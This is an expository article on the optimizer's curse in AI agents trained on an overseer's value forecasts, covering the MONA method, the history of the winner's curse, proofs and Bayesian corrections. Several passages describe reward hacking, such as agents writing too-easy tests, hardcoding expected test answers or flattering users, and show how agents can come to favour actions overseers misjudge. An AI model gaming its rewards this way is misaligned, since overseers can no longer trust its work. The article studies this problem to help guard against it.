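# The optimizer's curse in agents trained on an overseer's value forecasts

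## Training an agent on an overseer's forecasts

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. It occurs when someone estimates the value of several options imperfectly and picks the one with the highest estimate, as when an executive chooses an investment or a charity chooses a program to fund. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option can rank first by being overestimated.

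The optimizer's curse arises in AI training because some methods reward an agent for actions that an evaluator predicts will be useful, before anyone has seen whether they are. Some of the predictions are wrong, so training teaches the agent to take actions the evaluator has overrated as well as good ones.

### Two ways to reward an agent

An agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes a situation, takes an action and observes the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. For an agent built on a language model, the policy is the model itself, which gives each possible output a probability. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called a reward for its actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The overseer is the person, model or group that rates the actions.

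An agent might spend months building a booking system for a hospital, proposing a next step each morning, such as rewriting the database code or adding tests. The developers could train it on outcomes by waiting until the hospital is using the system, measuring how well it works, and crediting the result to the steps that led there. Or they could train it on predicted value by having an experienced engineer read each proposal that same morning and estimate how much it will help. The engineer's estimate is called a value forecast, and the agent receives it as its reward.

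Forecasts are convenient because the engineer can give an opinion on each step right away, while a finished booking system provides only one result for several hundred steps, months later. Safety researchers also want forecasts because of what an agent can learn when its reward depends on a measurement that its earlier actions can influence.

### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

The clearest statement of that reason comes from a team at Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. The name abbreviates Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in situation $s_i$, the action $a_i$ with the largest total of present and expected future reward:

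$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum still includes those rewards, training can teach the agent to do something at step 3 only because it increases the reward at step 40.

MONA deletes the sum. The agent maximizes the reward of the current step and nothing else, and that reward has two parts:

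$$r = r_I + r_A$$

The first part, $r_I$, is the instantaneous reward, which the step earns immediately. The second, $r_A$, is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the hospital project, $r_I$ might record whether today's code runs, and $r_A$ would be the engineer's forecast. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only because the overseer thought each step worthwhile. Paul Christiano had proposed "approval-directed agents" with a similar aim in 2014, and Farquhar and colleagues put the idea into a form that others could train and test.

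MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its designers would reject if they understood it, and the hack is multi-step when it requires at least two actions. In one example, an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which the tests will grade. If the first step is rewarded for the final grade, the agent can learn to write tests that are far too easy, even though each one is correct and looks fine on its own. Under MONA, the easy tests earn nothing extra for making the second step easier, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer them. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice the trick.

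The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of $r_A$. If the engineer scored each test suite by how well the later program did on it, easy tests would win approval because the program passed them, and the approval itself would reintroduce the incentive to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen when they let a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval. They arrange the possible constructions of $r_A$ on a scale. At the safest end, the overseer predicts how well they could complete the task themselves after the agent's action. Slightly less strictly, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right choice. The overseer could also hand the question to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a commissioned research team. Beyond that, the overseer simulates what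 would follow. At the far end, the overseer observes the real outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The safest ways to construct the overseer's reward all use forecasts. The overseer must score an action before seeing its outcome, which blocks multi-step hacks but also removes the most direct check on a bad forecast. For example, an engineer scoring a database rewrite can't see how it turned out first, so the score rests on their original guess.

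The DeepMind team acknowledges that MONA does not stop single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Examples are a chatbot that flatters its user and a coding agent that looks up the expected test answers and writes them straight into the program. The agent also keeps an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. The team advises dividing the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and combining MONA with better methods of judging. MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, that experts at first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. An overseer who could not foresee the point of such a move would not have rewarded it. The team recommended against using MONA on the systems of 2025 because the hacks it targets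 were still manageable.

One of their theorems shows that an agent that looks only one step ahead behaves optimally if the overseer's forecast, $r_A$, equals the exact future reward that the best possible policy would collect after the action. Real forecasts will be less accurate, which may cause problems other than hacking. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced exact approval with learned overseers in short training runs. The agents did not hack but mostly failed at the task, which Heath attributes to too little optimization.

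### Forecast, true value and error

Every value forecast splits into two parts. For an action $a$,

$$\text{forecast}(a) = \text{true value}(a) + \text{error}(a)$$

The true value is how much the action would help, by the standard the overseer is trying to predict. When luck affects the outcome, the true value can be defined as the expected value one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, as Luke Muehlhauser does in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The forecast error is the forecast minus the true value, so it is positive when the overseer has overestimated the action and negative when the overseer has underestimated it. Nobody sees the two parts separately. If the engineer writes down 14 for an action whose true value is 10, nobody can tell from the 14 that 4 of it is error.

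Suppose the agent now has four possible next steps, each of which would actually save the project ten days. The engineer forecasts savings of 6, 9, 11 and 14 days. These forecasts average ten, so the engineer has no general tendency to exaggerate. But the agent earns the most reward for the step rated 14, which will save four days fewer than forecast. With a new set of proposals, the errors would fall on different steps, and the agent would again earn the most reward for the step with the largest positive error.

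Real proposals differ in merit as well, which softens the effect. A step that would save thirty days can come out on top even if the engineer underrates it. Usually, though, the winner owes its place to both causes, some real advantage and some luck in the rating. (How much of each depends on the spread of the errors, the spread of the true values and the number of candidates.)

The engineer's pessimistic errors can't offset the optimistic ones, because the agent does not take the steps that the engineer underrated. It skips the proposal with a forecast of 6, and nobody learns that it was worth 10. An engineer who later audited only the completed steps would find the forecasts too high, and might conclude that the judgment behind them was biased when the problem was which forecasts the agent acted on.

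Training favors actions whose value the overseer overestimates, even when no one compares proposals side by side. Over many attempts, the agent tries different actions in similar situations, and the algorithm gradually shifts the policy's probability toward the ones with higher forecasts. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) uses the same decomposition for AI agents that repeatedly edit a program and keep the best-scoring version. The measured score is the true usefulness plus an error, and the winning version tends to be one whose error raised its score.

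The optimizer's curse does not require an agent that schemes or an overseer that is easy to fool. An overrated step can be honest work, and it may even be the best step available. The curse is therefore a milder problem than reward hacking in any single case, but it is harder to design away because it requires only errors in the forecasts and a choice between steps based on them. MONA's defense does not prevent it, because the error is in $r_A$, within a single step.

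### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea came from bidding on oil leases. In the 1960s, the Atlantic Richfield company won every tract it bid on in a lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, the company asked three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, to prevent a repeat. Their 1971 paper introduced the term "winner's curse". They argued that the highest bidder for a tract tends to be the company that has most overestimated the oil in it. A company's estimates for the tracts it wins therefore prove too high, even if its estimates for all the tracts were right on average. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) examined this hypothesis with a mathematical model and found that it held under much more general conditions.

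The economist Richard Thaler reviewed the evidence in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). In the clearest experiment, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in Boston. The students' average guess was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so selecting the highest bid more than offset their strong tendency to guess low. The field data are less clear. One study of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico found that 62 percent were dry and that firms lost an average of about $192,000 per lease. Another study, using different assumptions about prices and discount rates, found that the firms made profits on the same sales, though 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have made more by bidding less.

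J. Richard Harrison and James March extended the subject beyond auctions in *Decision making and postdecision surprises* (1984), which studied the gap between what a decision-maker expects from a chosen option and what it delivers. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that someone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased, and they complained that decision analysts did not appreciate this. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues had been working on a closely related problem, for chains of two-way choices, and published their paper in 2007. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Gelman counts three citations of that paper and partly blames its dull title. He also points out that the decision-maker expects too much from the choice without necessarily choosing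 badly, a distinction the word "curse" obscures.

### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse share the same arithmetic, and writers often swap the names. For example, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) uses the auction term for a language-model system that picks the best-measured of its own proposed changes, while crediting Smith and Winkler for the formula. In the winner's curse, rival bidders each estimate the value of one object, as when ten oil companies assess a single tract. The optimizer's curse instead involves one chooser estimating the value of many options, such as an engineer rating ten next steps for the hospital project.

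When ten companies estimate the oil in a tract of land, their estimates differ only because of error, since the tract holds the same oil whoever buys it. When an engineer rates ten steps, the ratings differ partly because of error and partly because some steps are better than others. The top rating is inflated, but it is still evidence about which step to take.

Unlike the agent, the winning oil company also pays a price that rises with its own overestimate. Thaler accordingly separates two forms of the winner's curse, in which the winner either loses money outright or merely earns less than it expected. Because the agent makes no such payment, only the second form carries over directly, as a step that helps less than forecast. An overrated step can do further harm only by displacing a better one.

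The bidder's remedy does not carry over to training the agent either. A company that understands the curse bids below its estimate, and lowers its bid further when it has more rivals. Kagel and Levin, in *Winner's Curse*, would reserve the term for companies that fail to make this correction and lose money as a result, and they complain that many economists use it more loosely. Lowering a bid changes whether the company wins and what it pays. If the hospital's engineer took three days off every forecast, the forecasts would be less optimistic, but their ranking would be the same, so the agent would learn to take the same steps.

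## Why the top-rated action is overrated on average

The optimizer's curse has a short proof, which assumes nothing about the shape of the errors.

### The basic inequality

Suppose the overseer rates $K$ actions, and action $i$ has true value $v_i$ and forecast $f_i$. Suppose also that the forecasts are unbiased, meaning that if the overseer rated an action many times, making fresh errors each time, the forecasts would average to its true value. That is, $\mathbb{E}[f_i]=v_i$ for every action, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those repetitions, with the true values held fixed.

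Let "top" be the action with the highest forecast and "best" the action with the highest true value. The top forecast is never lower than the forecast for the best action, because otherwise the best action would have ranked first. The same must then hold on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{top}}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{best}}]\;=\;v_{\text{best}}$$

So the top forecast is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value on the list. The action that earned this forecast can't be worth more than that, since nothing on the list is. Therefore

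$$\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{top}}-v_{\text{top}}]\;\ge\;0$$

and anyone who expects the chosen action to deliver its forecast should expect disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the proof in nearly this form. The expected disappointment is zero only if the overseer is certain to rank the best action first, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out.

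Marketing researchers who study A/B tests, in which a company tries several versions of a product and keeps the one that scores best, reach the same result by another route. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the first line from Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, and the maximum is one, the average of the function is at least the function of the averages. They also split the disappointment into two parts:

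$$f_{\text{top}}-v_{\text{top}}\;=\;(f_{\text{top}}-v_{\text{best}})\;+\;(v_{\text{best}}-v_{\text{top}})$$

The term $v_{\text{best}}-v_{\text{top}}$ is regret, the value lost by not taking the best action. The other term is the amount by which the top forecast exceeds the best action's value. An overseer who picks the best action has no regret but can still be disappointed, because the forecast for that action may be too high.

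### Unbiased for each action, biased for the chosen one

The chosen action is overrated on average even though it is always one of the $K$ actions and the overseer is unbiased about each of them, so the source of the bias is not obvious.

Suppose the hospital's agent has two possible steps each morning, A and B, and each would really save ten days. The engineer forecasts either 8 or 12 days for each step, with equal odds and independently. Four kinds of morning are then equally common:

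| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Step the agent takes | Forecast for that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | either | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | B | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | A | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | either | 12 |

Over all four mornings, the forecast for A averages 10, which is correct, but the forecast for the step taken averages 11. If the agent breaks ties with a coin, A's forecast averages 11 on the mornings when the agent takes A and 9 on the mornings when it takes B. The engineer's forecasts for A are therefore unbiased only if the average includes the mornings when the agent takes B. A forecast of 12 makes the agent more likely to take A, so the agent's taking A is evidence that the forecast was too high.

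Smith and Winkler used the same two-action setup, on a page that Ben-Haim reprints, to show how the result depends on whether errors go together. If the engineer always makes the same error on A and B, so that both get 8 or both get 12, the forecast for the chosen step averages 10 and there is no disappointment on average. If the errors always go in opposite directions, one step gets 12 every morning and the average overestimate doubles, from one day to two. Smith and Winkler expected errors to go together in practice, because estimates tend to share inputs. Rival plans for an oil field, for example, may all depend on one guess about how much oil it contains. Proposals for the hospital's software may likewise depend on one guess about how many bookings it will handle.

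### Three worthless actions

In Smith and Winkler's basic example, three actions are each worth exactly zero, and the forecasts of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three forecasts averages 0.85, so the chosen action's value is overestimated by 0.85 on average.

The top forecast is below zero only if the overseer underrates all three actions, which happens one time in eight. With ten worthless actions, it happens about one time in a thousand. To find the average top forecast, let $\Phi(x)$ be the chance that a single forecast is below $x$. The chance that all three are below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^3$, so the top forecast has density $3\,\Phi(x)^2\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density of a single forecast. The factor $3\,\Phi(x)^2$ is greater than 1 for forecasts above about the 58th percentile.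 Picking the highest of three therefore makes high forecasts more common and low ones rarer, which raises the mean from 0 to 0.85.

The average overestimate is proportional to the size of the errors. If the engineer's errors have an SD of four days, choosing the top-rated of three equally good steps will produce an average overestimate of 3.4 days. The overestimate also grows with the number of actions, but more and more slowly. It is 1.03 SDs for four actions, 1.54 for ten and around 2 for thirty. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes the figure for thirty from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook.

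Equal true values are the worst case, because then differences between forecasts contain no information about which action is better. To see how fast the problem fades, Smith and Winkler spread the three true values apart, to $-\Delta$, $0$ and $\Delta$, and kept the error SD at 1. Their paper printed the wrong numbers for this example. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them after a reader, Tim Nieman, noticed the mistake:

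| Separation $\Delta$ | Expected disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The disappointment still falls as the true values move further apart, but much more slowly than the paper suggested. When the true values of neighboring actions differ by one standard deviation of the forecast error, the overseer picks the best action 73 percent of the time and still overestimates the value of the chosen action by 0.54 on average.

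Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to a simulation error that they don't describe further. But the 2006 figures match one of the two parts in the split that Berman and colleagues later wrote down. At a separation of 1.0, the top forecast averages 1.22 and the best action is worth 1, a difference of 0.22. The 0.32 missing from the 2006 figure is the average regret. The simulation seems to have compared the top forecast with the value of the best action instead of the value of the action chosen.

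### True values and errors that both vary

The overseer in these examples faces a fixed list of true values. An agent in training meets new proposals all the time, some better than others, so it is more realistic to let the true values vary too. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and SD $s$, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD $e$, independently of the true values and of one another. Because variances of independent quantities add, the forecasts have the variance $s^2+e^2$. The reliability of the forecasts is the share of this variance that comes from real differences in value:

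$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

If all proposals are equally good, the reliability is 0, and if the overseer makes no errors, it is 1.

Reliability determines how much of a high forecast to believe. Write $V=v-m$ for how far an action's true value is above average, and $F=f-m$ for how far its forecast is above average. With normal distributions, the best guess of $V$ is a fixed fraction $c$ of $F$. To find the fraction, calculate the average of the product $VF$ in two ways. Since $F$ is $V$ plus an independent error, the average is $\mathbb{E}[V^2]=s^2$. And since the average of $V$ for a given forecast is $cF$, it is also $c\,\mathbb{E}[F^2]=c\,(s^2+e^2)$. So $c$ equals $h^2$, and

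$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid f]=m+h^2(f-m)$$

where the bar means "given". The best guess moves only a fraction $h^2$ of the way from the average to the forecast. The remaining fraction, $1-h^2$, is what the forecast probably owes to error. For an action rated below average, the same formula puts the best guess above the forecast, so the overseer has probably underrated it.

Eric Neyman works through this calculation in *How much do you believe your results* (2023) for an imaginary government program that tests 2,000 health interventions in trials. The interventions' true quality has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and each trial adds an error with an SD of 1, so the reliability is 0.5. An intervention that scores 4 is then probably worth about 2. If the error SD is 3 instead, the reliability drops to 0.1, and an intervention that scores 10 is probably worth only about 1.

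The symbol $h^2$ comes from genetics, where it stands for heritability. If a farmer breeds only from plants that are on average 10 centimeters taller than the rest of the crop, and the heritability of height is 0.4, the next generation will be about 4 centimeters taller than it would otherwise have been. The gain is less than 10 centimeters because the farmer also selected plants that were tall because they stood in good soil, which their offspring don't inherit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* points out that the same formula, called the "breeder's equation", applies to an AI system choosing among its own proposed changes.

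### The best of K

The formula for a single forecast needs one more ingredient to cover the winner of a comparison. Let $\kappa_K$ (kappa) be the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. The three worthless actions have already supplied one value, $\kappa_3\approx0.85$. In general,

$$\kappa_K=K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

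which usually requires a computer. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $K$ draws. By symmetry that is twice $\kappa_K$, so his figures of 3.078 for ten draws and 5.015 for a hundred give $\kappa_{10}\approx1.54$ and $\kappa_{100}\approx2.51$. A popular shortcut, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, is much too high for short lists. It gives 1.67 for four draws, when the right answer is 1.03.

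The forecasts have the SD $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, so the highest of $K$ averages $\kappa_K$ times that amount above the mean. A fraction $h^2$ of this advantage is real and the rest is error:

$$\text{expected overestimate of the top action}=(1-h^2)\,\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K$$

If $s=0$, this reduces to $e\,\kappa_K$, which is the case of equally good actions. If $e=0$, there is no overestimate.

Now suppose the hospital's agent chooses among ten steps each morning, and true values and errors both have an SD of one day. The forecasts then have an SD of $\sqrt2$ days, and the highest of the ten is on average $\sqrt2\times1.54=2.18$ days above the mean forecast. The reliability is one half, so the step with that forecast saves an average of 1.09 days more than an average step, and the engineer overestimates it by the other 1.09.

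With a hundred steps to choose from, the top forecast rises to 3.55 days, the true value of the chosen step to 1.77 and the overestimate to 1.77. A longer list gives the agent a better step and the engineer a bigger disappointment, in the same proportion. Changing the size of the errors has a different effect:

| Actions | SD of errors | Reliability | Top forecast | Its true value | Overestimate |
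|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Raising the error SD from 1 to 2 makes the top forecast much higher, but the step that receives it is worth less. The highest of ten forecasts from a careless engineer (error SD 2) is almost as high as the highest of a hundred from a careful one (error SD 1), yet the careful engineer's top-rated step is worth more than twice as much.

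The formula closely matches an independent simulation. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator comparing 30 programs whose true effects had an SD of 100 lives saved and whose estimates had an error SD of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top program's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25 percent above its true effect. The formula gives an average overestimate of 46 lives. Because the reliability is 0.8, it also gives an overestimate of exactly 25 percent of the true effect.

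The formula is only as good as its assumptions. titotal notes that a long tail in the errors, meaning that huge mistakes are more common than under a bell curve, would make the overestimate larger. A long tail in the true values would make it smaller, because a program that looks outstanding would then more often be outstanding. The formula also assumes that the overseer is equally accurate about every action. (If some kinds of action are harder to judge than others, the errors can also change which action ranks first.)

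The assumption that errors are independent is easier to relax. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* divides each error into an error common to every candidate and an individual error. For example, an engineer in a good mood might rate every step a day too high. This adds a day to the winner's overestimate on that occasion, but nothing on average if good and bad moods are equally frequent, so only the individual errors count in the formula. If half of the engineer's error variance were common to all ten steps, the average overestimate would fall from 1.09 days to 0.63.

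### Why a Bayesian expects no disappointment

If an overseer always reports its best guess given the evidence, those guesses should be right on average, including for the actions that the agent takes. This follows from the tower property of expectations, by which averaging the best guesses made in each situation gives the overall average. A commenter on Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* was confused by the curse for a long while because it seemed to violate this property. The commenter's explanation was that the payoffs are only estimates from samples, so the choice itself depends on chance. That is true, but the choice depends on chance in the same way when the overseer reports best guesses, and then the agent isn't disappointed on average. Whether the curse occurs depends on the sense in which the forecasts are "unbiased".

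The inequality assumed forecasts that are right on average for a given true value: if a step is worth 10 days, forecasts for it average 10. A best guess is right on average for a given forecast: among all the steps with a forecast of 10, the average worth is 10. Forecasts with this second property are called calibrated. Neyman asks, at the end of his essay, whether a measurement can be unbiased in both senses. It can't, unless it is perfect. If forecasts average out at the true value, then $\mathbb{E}[fv]=\mathbb{E}[v^2]$. If true values average out at the forecast, then $\mathbb{E}[fv]=\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. If both hold,

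$$\mathbb{E}[(f-v)^2]=\mathbb{E}[f^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[fv]+\mathbb{E}[v^2]=0$$

and there are no errors at all.

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any ratings, and updates it on the evidence. The average of the updated distribution is the posterior mean. Let $g_i$ be the posterior mean of action $i$ given all the forecasts, and let the agent choose an action $k$ by any rule that uses only those forecasts. Once the forecasts are in, the choice is settled, and the average true value of the chosen action is $g_k$ by definition. So

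$$\mathbb{E}[v_k-g_k]=0$$

The proof works equally well for the actions with the highest and lowest posterior means. In the example with ten steps, an engineer who halves every forecast will report 1.09 instead of 2.18 for the top step, and 1.09 is exactly what that step is worth on average. But the halved reports are biased in the other sense, because steps that are really two days better than average will get an average report of one.

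Some errors don't need this correction. Neyman contrasts noisy measurements with partial ones, which measure some of an action's effects exactly and leave the others at their prior average. Suppose the engineer knows exactly how much time each step will save on the database, but assumes an average effect on the user interface. If the two effects are unrelated, the forecasts will often be wrong, but the top one won't be too high on average, because steps with high forecasts have the same average effect on the interface as other steps. Whether an overseer's top forecasts are too high on average therefore depends on the source of the errors as well as their size. Real forecasts probably contain both kinds of error.

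The proof also implies what the statistician Philip Dawid described in 1994 as a selection paradox. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) reports his argument that a Bayesian should reach the same conclusion about a quantity whether they decided to study it beforehand or picked it out because of the results. So a Bayesian who has seen all the data doesn't need to lower an estimate further just because it ranked highest of ten.

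Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains why with the example of a laboratory that tests ten treatments and wants to estimate the effect of the one with the highest measured result. A prior with a known mean and SD is equivalent to having already seen the true effects of thousands of treatments, so the other nine noisy measurements add almost no information about the winner. They become informative if the prior itself is uncertain, for example if the engineer doesn't know whether this morning's proposals are a good batch. A Bayesian then uses all ten forecasts to estimate the batch's average.

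The exemption doesn't apply when the ten numbers describe the same thing. In Senn's example, a laboratory divides 200 measurements of one treatment into ten groups and reports only the group with the highest average, so even a Bayesian has to allow for the selection. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for experiments at Meta in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. A correct prior is enough when someone tests many different product changes and estimates the effects of those that passed, but an extra correction is needed when they test a single change repeatedly and look only at the tests it passed.

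The same distinction applies to an agent that could resubmit one proposal until the engineer happened to like it. With an error SD of 1 day, the highest of ten independent ratings of an average step is 1.54 days too high on average. Halving that rating, which was the right correction for ten different steps, would still leave an overestimate of 0.77 days.

The Bayesian also needs the right prior to avoid the curse. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises an apparent counterexample. A very flat prior, which treats a wide range of true values as about equally likely, barely changes the forecasts, so a Bayesian who uses one reports nearly the same numbers as an overseer who takes the forecasts at face value. It seems impossible that only one of them expects disappointment.

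The proof averages over the true values that actually occur. If the steps differed with an SD of 10 days and the error SD was 1, the highest of ten forecasts would be only about 0.15 days too high and would need almost no correction. But if the engineer assumes an SD of 10 when it is actually 1, the posterior mean for the top step will be 2.15 days, while the step will be worth 1.09. In a comment on Senn's article, Dawid warned that selecting after seeing the data can make Bayesian conclusions enormously more sensitive to the choice of prior. He thought a convenient standard prior could then produce results that nobody should believe.

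## When selection causes worse choices as well as disappointment

An engineer who takes the highest forecast at face value expects too much from that action, but it may still be the right one to take. Selection causes a worse choice only if corrected forecasts would have ranked a different action first. That depends on how the forecast errors differ between actions and on which other actions are available to the agent.

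### A wrong expectation without a wrong choice

In the ten-step example, where true values and errors both have an SD of one day, the top-rated step is worth 1.09 days more than an average step, and the engineer overestimates it by the same amount. The best step is worth, on average, 1.54 days more than an average step ($\kappa_{10}$ times the SD of the true values), so the regret, the value lost by not taking the best step, averages only 0.45 days.

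No other way of choosing from these forecasts would lower the average regret. If all the steps share one prior and one reliability, every best guess lies the same fraction $h^2$ of the way from the same average to the forecast. The best guesses $g_i$ and $g_j$ for two steps therefore differ by

$$g_i-g_j=h^2(f_i-f_j)$$

Since $h^2$ is positive, the step with the higher forecast also has the higher best guess. The engineer should halve the forecasts before promising the hospital anything, but the same step will still rank first. The remaining regret comes from not knowing enough, and only more accurate forecasts can reduce it. If the error SD were half a day, for example, the regret would fall to 0.16 days.

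In titotal's simulation of 30 charity programs, the program with the highest estimate was the best one in a narrow majority of runs. When it wasn't, the best one was usually among the top three. titotal still advised funding the top program, after checking the leading candidates more closely.

### When some forecasts are less reliable than others

The ranking can change once the engineer judges some steps better than others. Suppose one of this morning's proposals is to add tests to the payment code, which the engineer has seen done many times. Another is to replace the scheduler with a method that nobody at the company has used. True values have an SD of one day for both kinds of step, and all the numbers are in days above an average step:

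| Step | SD of errors | Reliability | Forecast | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (tests) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Unfamiliar (scheduler) | 2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

The new scheduler's raw forecast is twice that of the tests, but the best guess of its value is only half as high. There is a 73 percent probability that the tests are the better step. The scheduler would need a forecast above 6.0 to rank first, because a forecast for an unfamiliar step counts only a quarter as much as one for a familiar step.

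This kind of mistake is common because unreliable forecasts are more spread out. Forecasts for familiar steps have an SD of 1.1 days and those for unfamiliar steps an SD of 2.2 days, so unfamiliar steps appear more often at both the top and the bottom of the list, even though they are no better on average. Steps are chosen from the top, so an agent rewarded on raw forecasts will favor the kinds of action its overseer is worst at judging.

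titotal measured the cost in a second simulation with the same two reliabilities. It had 15 "grounded" programs, whose estimates had an error SD of 50 lives, and 15 "speculative" ones with an error SD of 200. The true effects had an SD of 100 lives in both groups. The highest raw estimate belonged to a speculative program 93 percent of the time, and usually this was the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programs altogether and funding the top grounded one saved nearly twice as many lives.

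The factor of two follows from the formula for the best of $K$. The average true value of the top action is $h^2\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\,\kappa_K$ above the mean, which simplifies to $s\,h\,\kappa_K$, where $h$ is the square root of the reliability. For 15 programs, this is 155 lives for the top grounded program and 78 for the top speculative one.

This doesn't mean an overseer should always prefer the action they are surer about. As titotal points out, one can be extremely certain how many lives an Xbox will save, but it is still a poor use of a charity's money. Reliability depends on how large the spread of the errors is relative to the spread of the true values. If the true values of unfamiliar steps had an SD of 4 days instead of 1, their reliability would also be 0.8. The scheduler's best guess for the unfamiliar step would then be 2.4 days, and it would have picked the right step by using the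 raw forecasts.

The ranking can also be wrong because some forecasts come from more searching than others. For example, a proposal that the agent resubmits until the engineer likes it has an unfair advantage over one that the engineer rated only once.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, give an example from finance. They built portfolios from 100 observations of the returns on 40 assets, using a method with a setting that controlled how strongly it guarded against unrepresentative data. With no protection, the method chooses the portfolio that scores best on those 100 observations, and choosing it for that score also inflates the score. A moderate level of protection actually performed best. They derived a formula for the inflation at each setting, and subtracting it from the scores identified the right level. The correction improved the decision because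 the inflation differed between settings.

Recurring biases toward certain kinds of action can change the ranking too, and training can turn them into habits.

### When the alternative has a known value

Suppose the hospital's agent can also spend the day on a backlog of routine bug fixes. Years of company records show that a day of this work saves 1.5 days more than an average proposal. The top proposal has an average forecast of 2.18, so it usually looks better than the backlog. But it is worth only 1.09 on average, so an agent that always chose it would lose an average of 0.41 days each time.

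A reliability of 0.5 requires the engineer to halve the forecasts, so a proposal must score above 3.0 to be a better bet than the backlog. The highest of ten forecasts exceeds 3.0 on about 16 percent of mornings, but it exceeds 1.5, the threshold for raw forecasts, on about 79 percent. An agent using raw forecasts would therefore abandon the backlog for a worse bet on roughly six mornings in ten.

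All ten proposals have the same reliability, so the forecasts rank them correctly among themselves. The backlog's value involves no forecast error, so its reliability is 1. Comparing a proposal with the backlog is therefore an extreme case of unequal error, and it comes up whenever the decision is whether to act at all. For example, an engineer who asks whether the top proposal is worth its cost is comparing an inflated forecast with a cost that has not been inflated.

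### Why common errors matter only in the second comparison

An error of the same size on every proposal has no effect on which proposal wins, but it can decide whether the winner beats the backlog. Suppose the forecast for step $i$ contains a common error $c$ and an individual error $\varepsilon_i$, so that $f_i=v_i+c+\varepsilon_i$. The common error cancels when the engineer compares two steps:

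$$f_i-f_j=(v_i-v_j)+(\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j)$$

When the engineer compares a step with an alternative of known value $d$, it does not:

$$f_i-d=(v_i-d)+c+\varepsilon_i$$

On an ordinary morning, the engineer might forecast 2.2 days for the top proposal. Halving that gives 1.1, so the agent should work on the backlog. If the engineer is in a good mood and adds a day to every forecast, the same proposal gets 3.2, which halves to 1.6, and the agent drops the backlog. Bad moods don't make up for this, because they make the agent pass over proposals that were worth taking.

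Subtracting three days from every proposal's forecast would leave the proposals' ranking unchanged, but it would likewise keep the agent on the backlog almost every morning. If the engineer ignored the records and rated the backlog by feel too, the good mood would raise the ratings of both the backlog and the proposals, and the effect would again cancel out.

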